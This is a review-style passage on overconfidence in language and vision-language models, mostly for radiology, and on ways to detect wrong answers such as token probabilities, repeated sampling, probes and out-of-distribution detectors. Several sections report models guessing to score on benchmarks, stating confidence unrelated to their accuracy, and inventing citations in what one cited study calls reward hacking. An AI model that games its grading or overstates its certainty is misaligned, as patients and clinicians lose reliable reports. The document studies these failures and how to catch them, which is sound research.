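Researchers have proposed several explanations for this overconfidence, and the strength of the evidence varies widely. The best-known explanation is a mathematical argument about how developers grade models. Experiments support a related claim about training rewards, but most of that evidence comes from small models answering written questions. The idea that models pick up their tone from expert writing is still conjecture.

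### Grading that rewards guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". Even a guess with a small chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Developers use these scores to choose between training methods and between versions of a model, which favors versions that guess.

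Now suppose that a wrong answer costs L points. The expected score for answering is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × L

Declining still scores zero, so answering pays only when p is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

To place this break-even point at a chosen threshold t, the grader sets t = L ÷ (1 + L) and solves for the penalty:

L = t ÷ (1 − t)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper mistakenly gives it as 2.) If a model has an 80% chance of being right, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points, so it should decline. Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the threshold and the penalty in every question.

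The imaginary model B, which is 95% sure of 60 scans and 32.5% sure of the other 40, shows how much the penalty matters:

| Score on 100 scans | Model B answers all of them | Model B declines the 40 doubtful ones |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 70 | 57 |
| Penalty of 3 | −20 | 48 |

Most real tests resemble the first row. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth might score that reply below a fair answer with factual errors.

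The version that *Nature* published in April 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, adds experiments on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Two of OpenAI's smaller models did as follows:

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

o4-mini answers more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it is also wrong nearly four times as often. When both models were instructed to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%. So o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often rather than knowing more.

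The same paper tested a simple safeguard on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice and withheld its answer if the two replies disagreed. Errors fell for all four, but so did accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 49% to 36% for Grok 4. A developer who judged methods by accuracy would have rejected the safeguard. The team also told the models that declining would earn 0.75 or 0.9 points, which creates the same incentives as deducting 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. Under this scoring, all four models without the safeguard did worse than if they had declined every question.

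The incentive has therefore been proved, and the experiments show that ordinary grading penalizes at least one method of reducing errors. They don't show that grading made any of these models overconfident. To show that, someone would have to train the same model under two grading schemes.

### Objections to the guessing argument

Ordinary grading explains why a model answers, but not why it sounds sure. A model that guesses "melanoma" and says it is only 30% confident earns the same point as one that claims to be certain. Grading gives a model no reason to express doubt, but it doesn't reward certainty either, so something else must push the stated confidence up.

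Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that rewarding a model for declining to answer could teach it to write "I don't know", but not when to write it. Their reason is that a transformer, the type of network behind these models, only continues patterns in text and has no internal representation of what it does and does not know. They think only an external check can prevent false answers. They built one, the Licensing Oracle, which compares each claim with a structured store of facts and blocks any that fail.

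OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, replies to claims of this kind that models can decline when they are uncertain. But this assumes that models can tell when they are uncertain, which Ackermann and Emanuilov deny. The SimpleQA results are a better reply. GPT-5-mini was right on 43% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only 22% when it had to answer nearly all of them. If it had no usable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, the two rates would be about the same. The Licensing Oracle shows that an external check can work, but not that nothing else can. It would also be little help with a new scan, because no store of facts contains the correct reading.

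A more practical difficulty is that users rarely state a threshold and errors differ in severity, as the *Nature* paper concedes. With a single penalty, missing a brain hemorrhage counts the same as misnaming a harmless cyst.

### A written number and an internal probability

Suppose that a model looks at a head CT and assigns a probability of 0.6 to "hemorrhage" as the next word and 0.4 to "infarct". It writes "hemorrhage". The user asks how sure it is, and the model calculates which number is likely to come next in this conversation. It may well write "95%". Two different quantities are involved:

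internal probability = P("hemorrhage" | image, question)

written number = a token drawn from P(number | image, question, "hemorrhage")

No step copies the 0.6 into the text, so the confidence a model states need not match it, though training can make the two agree. When Gemini 1.5 Pro stated the same confidence for nearly every wrist X-ray, it was probably repeating a common phrase that had nothing to do with the particular X-ray.

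Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured both written confidence and token probability in one model. They used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to improve how Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answers questions that draw on several paragraphs of text. Its written confidence had an AUROC of 0.50, which is chance, while the average probability of the tokens in its answer had an AUROC of 0.72. So the model's calculations contained information about which answers were wrong that its written confidence did not reflect. On other sets of questions the difference was smaller, 0.50 against 0.60.

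The internal probability was about as poorly calibrated as the written number, though, with a calibration error of 0.36 compared with 0.37. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually settles on an answer while it reasons, so it gives the answer's tokens probabilities close to 1 by the time it writes them. Internal probabilities also depend on wording. If a model divides its probability between "hemorrhage" and "bleed", the probability of either word understates its confidence in the diagnosis.

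*ConfTuner* (2025) directly trains the confidence number a model states. It uses a form of the Brier score as a penalty and proves that this penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right. Ordinary training on text instead rewards a model for predicting whatever number the original writer used.

### Rewards and human preferences

Developers first train a model to predict text (pretraining), then adjust it with further examples and rewards, often based on which of two replies people prefer. The early evidence that this second stage harms calibration comes from GPT-4. Plots that OpenAI published in 2023, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the probabilities GPT-4 assigned to multiple-choice options were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. These were internal probabilities, so the plots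 don't show what happened to the confidence that GPT-4 stated in words.

Kalai and colleagues also give a theoretical reason. Pretraining penalizes a model by −log P(the text that came next). If the model's high probabilities were generally too high, scaling them down would lower the average penalty, so training tends to correct the error. Training that rewards replies people like includes no such correction. It could even reward confidence directly, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) asserts that it does, whether or not the answer is correct. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites evidence that human raters prefer replies that agree with them, which is a slightly different claim.

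More recent work has compared models before and after the second stage. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, asked twelve open models at different stages of training 900 questions on law, science and medicine and counted invented citations. The rate was 4.8% in models that had only been pretrained and 56.7% in those trained further. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the fully trained models but not in the pretrained ones. Naboulsi also trained a simple scoring model on the surface features of citations, without any information on whether the sources existed. It gave the higher score to the fully trained models' output 86% of the time, mainly because those models cited more.

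An invented citation makes an answer look better supported than it is, which is similar to overconfidence but not the same. Naboulsi did not vary the reward, and concedes that the fully trained models may simply have been better at following instructions. A model that has only learned to continue text may not supply citations when asked. Still, graders can reward appearances. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), longer replies can score higher on HealthBench, a test of health conversations, without being more useful. OpenAI now adjusts the scores for length.

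The nearest thing to a controlled test of rewards is the experiment by Damani and colleagues. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A second copy also had to state its confidence, and its reward was

reward = outcome − (confidence − outcome)²

The first term is the plain reward and the second is the Brier penalty. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 70% confidence earns 0.70 − 0.21 = 0.49 on average, while stating 100% earns 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The plain reward alone would be 0.70 in both cases.

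| Training | Accuracy, training task | Calibration error, training task | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right/wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward including confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The right/wrong reward seems to have improved calibration on the training task only because accuracy rose. A model that is right 63% of the time and always states 100% confidence has a calibration error of exactly 0.37. On the other tasks, accuracy barely changed and calibration got worse, again to about the level of a model that always states 100% confidence. Including confidence in the reward barely lowered accuracy and greatly reduced calibration error, though an error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tasks is still large.

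This is good evidence that rewards affect overconfidence, but the first copy never practiced stating its confidence during training, so practice may explain part of the difference. The experiment rewarded correct answers to text questions, so it did not test rewards based on human preferences or questions about images.

Rewarding confidence can also make a model less accurate. If the penalty in the formula were doubled, an answer with a 30% chance of being right and a stated confidence of 30% would score 0.30 − 2 × 0.21 = −0.12 on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0% would score zero, so the model would score higher by giving up on hard questions. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) found that poorly designed rewards reduce accuracy, mostly on harder questions.

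### The tone of expert writing

Much published writing about scans comes from people who could read them. Eurorad, for example, is a collection of teaching cases run by the European Society of Radiology. Each case has a short history, several images with notes by radiologists, a final diagnosis and a discussion of how to reach it. An editorial board reviews each case before publication. The person writing up a case knows the diagnosis and has chosen images that show it, so an assertive caption is usually justified.

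A model that learns from such captions could learn to write assertively about scans in general. Selection made that tone appropriate for the captions, but nobody has checked that the model can read the scan a patient has just uploaded. This explanation would fit the assertive reports that models invent when an image is missing.

The explanation is plausible but still conjecture. Everyday radiology reports are full of hedges such as "cannot exclude", and models may have learned from many of these reports too. To test the explanation properly, researchers would train two copies of a model on the same images, one with assertive captions and one with hedged captions, and compare how confident the copies are when they are wrong.

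### Medical fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a model on medical material might make it more accurate but also more overconfident. Du and colleagues suggest it may impair calibration. In their tests on medical images, the medical model LLaVA-Med had an average calibration error of 0.44, compared with 0.33 and 0.28 for two general-purpose models of similar size.

However, MedVLM-R1, also a medical model, had the lowest error, 0.26. Its developers used reinforcement learning, so perhaps the method of fine-tuning matters more than the medical content. The four models also differ in other ways, and Du and colleagues did not test any of them before and after fine-tuning. They report no accuracy figures either, so LLaVA-Med may have scored badly because it was less accurate, not because it stated higher confidence. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that medical fine-tuning improves accuracy but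 worsens calibration.

Medical training also does not guarantee better accuracy. Yao, Wang and colleagues (*Medical Thinking with Multiple Images*, 2026) turned Eurorad cases into multiple-choice questions with an average of more than six images each. The medical model MedGemma-27B got 31.8% right, while Qwen3.5-27B, a newer general-purpose model of the same size, got 50.6%.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

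Reasoning helps most when the model already has all the information it needs to work out the answer. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", whereas the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted one. But reasoning can't recover a detail of a scan that the vision encoder has lost.

Reasoning before answering can also increase a model's confidence without new evidence, because the reasoning it has already written becomes part of the input for its final answer. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) measured an effect of this kind in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The model had to predict how confident experts were in statements from the UN's climate panel and the World Health Organization's cancer research agency. With no reasoning, it overstated the experts' confidence by 6 points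 on the climate statements and 15.6 on the cancer ones. With a reasoning budget of a few hundred tokens, the figures rose to 21.3 and 35.6. The test compared the model's answers with expert opinion, so it doesn't show how often the model was wrong.

The effect of reasoning on calibration may depend on the amount. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) found that a little reasoning improved calibration by catching slips, but that calibration was worst with a moderate amount, because the model had committed to an answer without testing it much. With a great deal of reasoning, the model sometimes abandoned a bad first idea and calibration improved again, though the model remained overconfident. This pattern could help explain why other tests, such as the one of the Qwen models on radiology questions, found that reasoning helped.

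On medical images, the effect of longer reasoning seems to depend on whether the model has read the images correctly. Yao and colleagues found that longer reasoning raised accuracy when the model had done so. When it had misread the images, the gains were small or unstable, and longer reasoning sometimes amplified the misreading. Of the 44 reasoning steps in which they identified errors, 34 involved misunderstanding an image. Accuracy improved when they gave models expert descriptions of each image, but it barely improved and sometimes fell when the models worked from their own descriptions.

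## Signals that a model is out of its depth

If a model's wrong readings differed measurably from its right ones, a system could pass the doubtful scans to a radiologist. The model's stated confidence is the easiest signal to measure, but it is usually a poor guide to whether a reading is right. Researchers have also tested the probability the model assigns to its answer, agreement between repeated answers, the effect of changing the image, and activity inside the model. Several of these signals separate wrong answers from right ones better than stated confidence does, but mostly on tasks the model already does fairly well.

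### Hard cases and tasks beyond the model

A model can fail on a scan for two reasons. The case may be hard, such as a faint bleed on a head CT, even though the model is generally good at the task. Alternatively, the image or task may be outside the model's competence, so that it gets even plain examples wrong.

A model often shows signs of uncertainty on hard cases. It may split its probability between two diagnoses or give different answers when asked the same question again. Outside its competence, a model can be wrong without showing these signs. Mall and colleagues used an image generator to make a chest X-ray with an apple in the chest, and showed it to Harrison.Rad 1.5, their language model for radiology. It reported a breast prosthesis, and its confidence stayed high when they challenged the reading. The model had not learned to identify apples in a chest, and a prosthesis was the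 closest match among the things it had learned to find.

Models can also fail on ordinary images. *Zero-shot evaluation of open vision-language models as System 1 decision models* (Erickson and Salehi, 2026) tested whether five models could judge how badly movement had blurred each of 436 brain MRI scans. Experts had rated 70% of the scans as moderately or severely affected. Three of the models answered "none or minimal" for at least 99% of the scans, with an average probability of 0.72 to 0.83. The models received the slices one at a time and the results were averaged, which may have hidden blurring that affected only a few slices. Even so, nobody could have told from these probabilities that most of the answers were wrong.

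The signals also differ in what they require and what they cost:

| Signal | What it requires | Extra cost per scan |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The text of the reply | A few tokens |
| Token probability | A server that returns probabilities | Almost none |
| Agreement between repeated answers | The text of each reply | About 10 to 20 replies |
| Comparison with an altered or missing image | Control over the image sent | 1 to 20 replies |
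| Probes on internal activations | The model's internals and labeled cases | Almost none |
| Out-of-distribution detector | A collection of familiar images | One pass through an image encoder |
| Trained confidence | Labeled cases and the ability to retrain the model | Almost none after training |

### The probability behind the answer

Some servers return the model's reply with the probability the model gave to that answer. To make that probability easy to read, Erickson and Salehi labelled each possible answer with a letter and told the model to reply with one letter, because whole answers can begin with the same word, as "MR Safe" and "MR Unsafe" do.

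The server returns the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. In Erickson and Salehi's illustration, a question about the type of an MRI scan gives −0.22 for C, −1.70 for D and −5.30 for A. Tokens that are not options drop out, and the rest become probabilities:

probability of C = e^−0.22 ÷ (e^−0.22 + e^−1.70 + e^−5.30) = 0.80 ÷ 0.99 = 0.81

The same calculation gives 0.18 for D and 0.01 for A. The model's answer is C, with a confidence of 81%.

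On written medical questions, token probability predicts whether a model's answer is correct much better than the model's stated confidence does. In *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models from 2024 or earlier on 2,522 questions from US medical licensing exams. For GPT-4o, the AUROC was 0.70 for stated confidence and 0.87 for token probability. The corresponding figures were 0.58 and 0.84 for Llama 3.1-70b, and 0.51 and 0.71 for the small Phi-3-Mini.

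GPT-4o was right on 98% of answers with token probabilities above the cut-off that best separated right answers from wrong ones, and on 66% of those below it. That cut-off rounds to 100%, so even an answer with a token probability of 99% fell in the less reliable group. Token probabilities can therefore rank answers well even when they don't accurately estimate the chance that an answer is right.

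Token probability was also a weaker signal in less accurate models, which are the ones a hospital would most want to be warned about. On exam questions from mainland China, its AUROC fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1-8b.

A model's confidence can be a worse guide to its accuracy on images than on text. Erickson and Salehi compared the accuracy of all of a model's answers with that of its most confident half, which should be higher if confidence tracks accuracy. When Qwen3.8-27B, a general-purpose model, identified the findings mentioned in the text of chest CT reports, it got 95.4% right overall and 99.3% in the confident half. When it looked for the same 18 findings in the CT images of 100 patients, it got 27.7% right overall and 25.8% in the confident half. Gemma 4 31B's accuracy on the images was 44.3% overall but 25.0% in the confident half, so discarding its less confident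 answers greatly lowered its accuracy.

A bias toward "yes" probably explains this. Qwen3.8-27B answered "yes" to 88% of the questions about the images, but the findings were present in only 17% of cases. The researchers also scored each scan by its most suspicious slice, as Yang and colleagues had done, so one false alarm among nearly 50 slices could produce a confident "yes". If the most confident answers were nearly all "yes", most of them would be wrong.

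Some errors of this kind are easy to repair. On another task, Qwen3.8-27B had to identify which of four types of MRI it was given. Its probability for FLAIR was higher on FLAIR scans than on others, but it never answered "FLAIR" because it gave T2, another type, a higher probability. A correction fitted to a few labeled scans could fix that. No correction would help much on the position of central venous catheters, because all five models ranked those X-rays at close to chance.

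A hospital that runs its own model can read token probabilities, but many commercial services restrict access to them, and ordinary chatbot users never see them. Because of these restrictions, Bentegeac and colleagues had to leave Claude and Gemini out of their study in 2024.

### How the request changes the answer

When token probabilities are unavailable, a developer can ask the model to write out a probability for every possible diagnosis, but this request can change the diagnosis. In *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model*, Sinhal, Sinhal and Sinhal (2026) tested this in November 2026 on MedGemma-27B, which had to assign each of about 17,000 microscope images of bowel tissue to one of nine types.

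Random guessing among the nine types would be right 11% of the time. Accuracy was 38% on the main set and 42% on images from another hospital when the prompt asked for the three most likely types with their probabilities. It was 22% and 27% when the prompt asked for a probability for all nine.

Accuracy fell with the nine-type prompt because it ended with an instruction to add no commentary, reasoning or chosen answer, not because it listed more types. Developers often include such an instruction so that software can read the reply. On a sample of 1,800 images, accuracy was 38.7% with the three-type prompt, 17.8% with the nine-type prompt, and 38.2% with the nine-type prompt without that instruction. With the instruction, MedGemma-27B gave about four fifths of the images the same label.

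Asking for confidence reduced accuracy much less in three other models. They lost between 2 and 5 percentage points, compared with about 21 for MedGemma-27B on the same samples. Developers still need to recheck accuracy whenever they add a request for confidence, because the model may then be reporting its confidence in a worse set of answers.

The format also affected how well confidence identified errors. A single stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 on the main set, no better than chance, partly because the model used only four different values. The spread of the three written probabilities scored 0.59 on the main set and 0.68 at the other hospital. The spread of the token probabilities at the start of the answer scored 0.72 on the main set and 0.71 at the other hospital. It also identified errors better than the agreement between five replies to reworded prompts did, with a fifth of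 the calls.

### Asking again

Agreement between repeated replies requires no access to probabilities, only enough randomness for the replies to differ.

Counting exact words fails when a model expresses the same diagnosis in different ways. Semantic entropy deals with this by grouping the replies by meaning first. It then measures how spread out the groups are:

entropy = −sum over groups of (share of replies in the group × log₂ of that share)

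Suppose a model reads a head CT ten times. It answers "ischemic stroke" three times, "cerebral infarct" three times, "brain infarction" twice and "hemorrhage" twice. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives shares of 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 and an entropy of 1.97 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four answers. But the first three wordings mean the same thing here. Grouping the answers by meaning gives shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.72 bits. This entropy would be zero if all ten answers had the same meaning. The model is fairly consistent about the diagnosis, and most of the variation is in the wording.

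The grouping usually needs another language model, which can also make mistakes. It might put "acute infarct" and "old infarct" in one group, although they require very different treatment.

Semantic entropy has had only a modest benefit on medical images. Byun and colleagues compared it with a simple vote count in three mid-sized open models. On open-ended radiology questions, semantic entropy had AUROCs of 0.67, 0.75 and 0.72, and the vote count had 0.65, 0.75 and 0.69. On yes-or-no questions, where the answers have hardly any wording to group, semantic entropy had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.61.

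In their ultrasound study, Han and colleagues compared stated confidence with agreement over 20 replies to each case. They also devised a hybrid of the two, which they calculated for each answer option and whose highest value they used as the model's confidence:

hybrid score = share of replies choosing the option × average stated confidence in those replies

If 12 of 20 replies choose option A with an average confidence of 80%, its score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. If the other eight choose B with an average of 90%, its score is 0.36, so the model's answer is A with a score of 0.48. The AUROCs were as follows:

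| Model | First stated confidence | Agreement over 20 replies | Hybrid score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Agreement was clearly useful for Gemini 3 Pro, whose first stated confidence was almost useless. For the other three models, the differences are too small to confirm with 94 cases. Han and colleagues emphasize that only the hybrid was statistically significant in all four models. But for GPT-4o, the hybrid's AUROC of 0.63 has a confidence interval of 0.51 to 0.75, and the interval for stated confidence is 0.49 to 0.70. The lower bounds fall just on either side of 0.50, the value expected by chance, which is not evidence that the hybrid is better.

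Han and colleagues designed the hybrid after collecting the data and tested it on the same cases, so it may do less well on new cases. Its calibration error for GPT-5 was 0.10, compared with 0.18 for the first stated confidence. Some of this improvement is automatic, because the models were overconfident and multiplying two numbers below 1 always gives a lower number.

Repeating the question takes a lot of time and many tokens when a model reasons at length. GPT-5 took an average of 71 seconds to answer once and nearly half an hour to answer 20 times, using about 128,000 tokens. Sending the requests at the same time would shorten the wait but not reduce token use. Han and colleagues found that about ten replies were enough for stable estimates. Models that answer in a few words use far fewer tokens. In Byun and colleagues' tests, 20 short answers to an open-ended question came to roughly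 140.

### Errors that repeat

Repeated sampling exposes an error only if the model sometimes gives a different answer. If the model gives the same wrong answer with probability q each time, the chance that n replies all agree on it is

chance of unanimous error = qⁿ

Suppose that each time a model is asked about a scan, it gives the same wrong diagnosis with probability q. If q = 0.6, 20 replies will almost never be unanimous, so the disagreement is a warning. If q = 0.99, all 20 will give the wrong diagnosis 0.99²⁰ = 82% of the time, and the user may well trust them more than a single report.

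Han and colleagues suspect errors of this kind in Gemini 3 Pro, whose replies were the most consistent of the four models'. Taking the majority answer from 20 replies instead of the first reply raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 46 to 52 of the 94 cases, but lowered Gemini's from 70 to 68. The two-case drop could easily be chance, but a majority vote can't correct an error that most of the replies share.

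Asking other models may not help either. On the blurred MRI scans, three models answered "none or minimal" nearly every time, and Gemma 4 31B did so 95% of the time. These four would usually have agreed with one another, and on most scans they would all have been wrong. Only two of them shared an underlying model. The fifth model, MedGemma 1.5 4B, had the opposite bias and rated 93% of the scans as severely affected.

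### Changing the image

Another check is to keep the question and change the image. The simplest version is to send one extra request with the image blacked out or missing. If the diagnosis stays the same, the model may have based it on the question instead of the image, though the diagnosis could still be right.

Byun and colleagues used a subtler change. They adopted a method called VASE, which collects ten replies to the original image and ten to a slightly altered version that should have the same diagnosis. It groups the replies by meaning and contrasts the two sets to produce a score, and a higher score suggests that the answer is poorly grounded in the image. Their hallucination-aware calibration combines this score with the model's confidence:

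new confidence = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a × old confidence + b × image score + d))

The researchers fit a, b and d to cases with known answers, and b comes out negative, so a high image score lowers the confidence. With invented values of a = 3, b = −2 and d = −1, two answers that both have an old confidence of 0.9 but have image scores of 0.2 and 1.5 would get new confidences of 0.79 and 0.21. Platt scaling would give both answers the same new confidence because it uses only the old one.

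Across eight models, the method raised AUROC by 5.3 points on average and by 7.3 points on open-ended questions. It helped most when the original signal was poor. For example, it raised the AUROC of InternVL3-8B's stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.61 to 0.74. The gains were inconsistent on yes-or-no questions, where the AUROC of LLaVA-NeXT-7B's stated confidence fell slightly. For these questions, the gap between the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" was usually a better second signal than VASE, but using it requires access to those scores.

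A hospital could collect the labeled cases the method requires, since Byun and colleagues got most of the benefit from 10 to 25 cases, and the results leveled off at around 100 to 200. Generating 20 extra replies for every new question is the larger burden.

Tests of grounding can identify answers that don't come from the image, but not wrong answers that do. In the apple example, Mall and colleagues' heatmap, which marks the parts of the image that most influenced the answer, was concentrated on the apple. The model was using the image, so a blank chest would presumably have changed its answer, and the reading would have passed.

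### Signals inside the model

Anyone who runs a model can also train probes on its activations, the numbers it computes while producing a reply. To build a probe for rib fractures, Mall and colleagues averaged the activations for X-rays with a rib fracture and subtracted the average for X-rays without one. How far a new X-ray's activations lie in the direction of this difference indicates whether the model has encoded a fracture. Probes had an average AUROC of 0.87 for 17 chest findings and 0.90 for 24 bone and joint findings.

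These probes detect findings, not errors. A system might compare their output with the written report and flag a case if, say, the probe indicates a collapsed lung that the report doesn't mention. Mall and colleagues did not test this. *Mirage Probes* came closer to detecting errors by probing for answers that did not depend on the image.

Harrison.Rad 1.5 also has an experimental confidence score based on three internal measurements. The first is how widely the model spreads its attention over the input as it writes the last token. The second is how much attention varies between the parts of the model that direct it, called attention heads. The third is how erratically the size of the model's internal numbers changes from layer to layer. The system combines these into an uncertainty value and subtracts it from 1 to get the confidence score. It also corrects for a few tokens that attract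 attention whatever they contain, which make the model's attention look more focused than it is.

Mall and colleagues tested the confidence score on a faint X-ray of a hand, taken by Wilhelm Röntgen in 1895 or 1896, and added an off-topic question. The score was 0.76, compared with 0.79 to 0.82 after the correction on their ordinary examples, a lung mass and a broken ankle.

Mall and colleagues regard the drop in confidence as the behavior a trustworthy signal should have. That is generous, because the difference was a few points on one image and they give no information on how much the score varies among ordinary scans. They also changed the image and the question at once, so it isn't clear which change mattered. In these two demonstrations, confidence fell slightly when the model answered correctly about the hand and stayed high when it called an apple a prosthesis. They do acknowledge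 that the score is uncalibrated and that the evidence is only qualitative.

Heatmaps need similar caution as a sign of reliability, because a model can use the right part of an image and still reach the wrong conclusion. In 90.2% of cases in one set of chest X-rays, Harrison.Rad 1.5's heatmap fell on the region that radiologists had marked, but only 61.2% of its answers were right.

### Detecting unfamiliar images

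An out-of-distribution detector checks the image before the model answers. One common design measures how far the encoder's representation of the image is from its representations of familiar images, and the system rejects the image if the distance is above a set limit. The detector doesn't use the model's answer, so the model's overconfidence can't affect its result.

A detector like this should easily reject a photograph of a cat sent to a chest X-ray system. The apple is harder to reject because most of the image looks like a normal chest X-ray, and an encoder that represents apples and prostheses similarly would place the image among familiar ones. Mall and colleagues write that their system already rejects out-of-distribution inputs, but they give no figures for how many it misses or how many good scans it wrongly rejects.

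The method also checks only the image, not the task. The chest X-rays on which models fail to judge the position of a catheter and the MRI scans with motion blur are all ordinary scans of their type, so a detector could correctly accept them as familiar and the model would still fail. The detector would also accept most hard cases, since a faint fracture barely changes an X-ray. It is also hard to decide what counts as familiar to a general-purpose chatbot, because its developer may have trained it on almost every kind of picture.

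A model's reply can wrongly suggest that it has detected an image it can't classify. Sinhal and colleagues replaced the tissue images with a plain gray square. With the nine-type prompt that banned a chosen answer, MedGemma-27B gave all nine types a probability of zero every time. But when they sent random visual noise, which also contains no tissue, it returned a usable set of probabilities more than 99.9% of the time. It also gave all zeros for 46% of the real images of fat in the main set. The zeros evidently depended on how plain an image was rather than on whether the model could classify it.

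### Training a model to score itself

Developers can train a model to give better confidence estimates instead of extracting a signal from a finished model. Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues did this in *Just how sure are you?* (June 2026) with two small models, MedGemma-4B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They prepared four versions of each training question, combining either the real image or a black one with either the original answer options or new wrong ones. They collected ten replies to each version and used the share of correct answers as the target for the model's confidence.

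An extra penalty taught the models how much their confidence should depend on the image:

penalty = (change in confidence − change in accuracy)²

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with the image and 30% of the time when the image is blacked out. Its confidence should then also drop by 50 points when the image is blacked out. If it drops by only 5 points, from 90% to 85%, the training penalty is the squared difference between the two drops, (0.05 − 0.50)² ≈ 0.20. Models trained without this penalty were worse at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

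Senoglu and colleagues trained both models on questions from OmniMedVQA and tested them on new questions from the same collection and on two other collections:

| Model and test | Accuracy after training | AUROC, before → after | Calibration error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, OmniMedVQA | 80.5% | 0.63 → 0.93 | 0.15 → 0.18 |
| MedGemma-4B, PMC-VQA | 46.3% | 0.53 → 0.64 | 0.45 → 0.10 |
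| MedGemma-4B, MedXpertQA | 23.4% | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.66 → 0.18 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, OmniMedVQA | 66.0% | 0.57 → 0.88 | 0.38 → 0.14 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, PMC-VQA | 49.0% | 0.52 → 0.70 | 0.50 → 0.06 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, MedXpertQA | 19.4% | 0.50 → 0.49 | 0.79 → 0.31 |

On questions like those in training, the models became very good at telling right answers from wrong ones. The benefit was smaller on PMC-VQA and disappeared on MedXpertQA, the hardest test, where the models' accuracy was close to chance. None of the four other methods the team tried was better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones on MedXpertQA either.

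MedGemma-4B's calibration on MedXpertQA improved after training. Its accuracy was then 23.4% and its calibration error 0.18, so its average confidence can't have been above 42%. A user might take such low confidence as a warning that the whole task is beyond the model, which would be useful even if the user can't tell from it which answers are wrong.

But the training may have produced the low confidence without the model recognizing anything unfamiliar. It included a penalty for moving away from 50% confidence, and for MedGemma-4B this had four times the weight of the penalty for missing the target. If those were the only two penalties, the best confidence for a question with a chance p of being right would be

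best confidence = 0.2 × p + 0.8 × 0.5

This is 58% for a question that the model gets right 90% of the time, and 45% for one that it gets right 23% of the time. A tendency toward middling values could therefore explain both the modest confidence on the hardest test and the slightly worse calibration on the easiest one.

Developers can also turn a language model into a decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text. Clef, one of the models in Erickson and Salehi's study, is a version of Qwen3.8-27B adapted in this way. On the chest CT images, Clef had a calibration error of 0.07 and an accuracy of 78%, compared with 0.44 and 28% for Qwen3.8-27B. However, answering "no" every time would have been right 83% of the time, because the findings were uncommon. On X-rays with tubes and catheters, Clef had the lowest calibration error in the study, 0.025. It still never answered "yes"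 for any of the five rarest labels, which shows that a model can be well calibrated on average and miss every case of a rare problem.

In *OmniMed-Jev*, Tang and Chen (2026) trained a decision model and a text-writing version of the same medical model on the same images. When the models had to choose a single class, the decision model's calibration error was 0.08, compared with 0.26 for the text-writing version. When they had to report which findings a chest X-ray showed, the errors were 0.01 and 0.30. The two models had similar accuracy on both tasks.

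Part of this difference may come from how Tang and Chen measured the text-writing version. That version gives no probability for each option, so they reconstructed one from the probabilities of the words. On blood cell counting, the reconstruction never gave the highest probability to the right number, although the counts the model wrote were closer to the truth than OmniMed-Jev's. The decision model also received more detailed training on each image. Better calibration did not always mean better ranking. On chest X-ray findings, OmniMed-Jev's probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the reconstructed probabilities did.

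OmniMed-Jev's probabilities always add up to 1 over the options it receives. When Tang and Chen removed the right answer from the list, the model usually chose a plausible runner-up. A patient whose disease isn't on the list will therefore still get a diagnosis, unless the developer included an option such as "none of these" and trained the model to use it.

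## Deciding when to answer and when to refer

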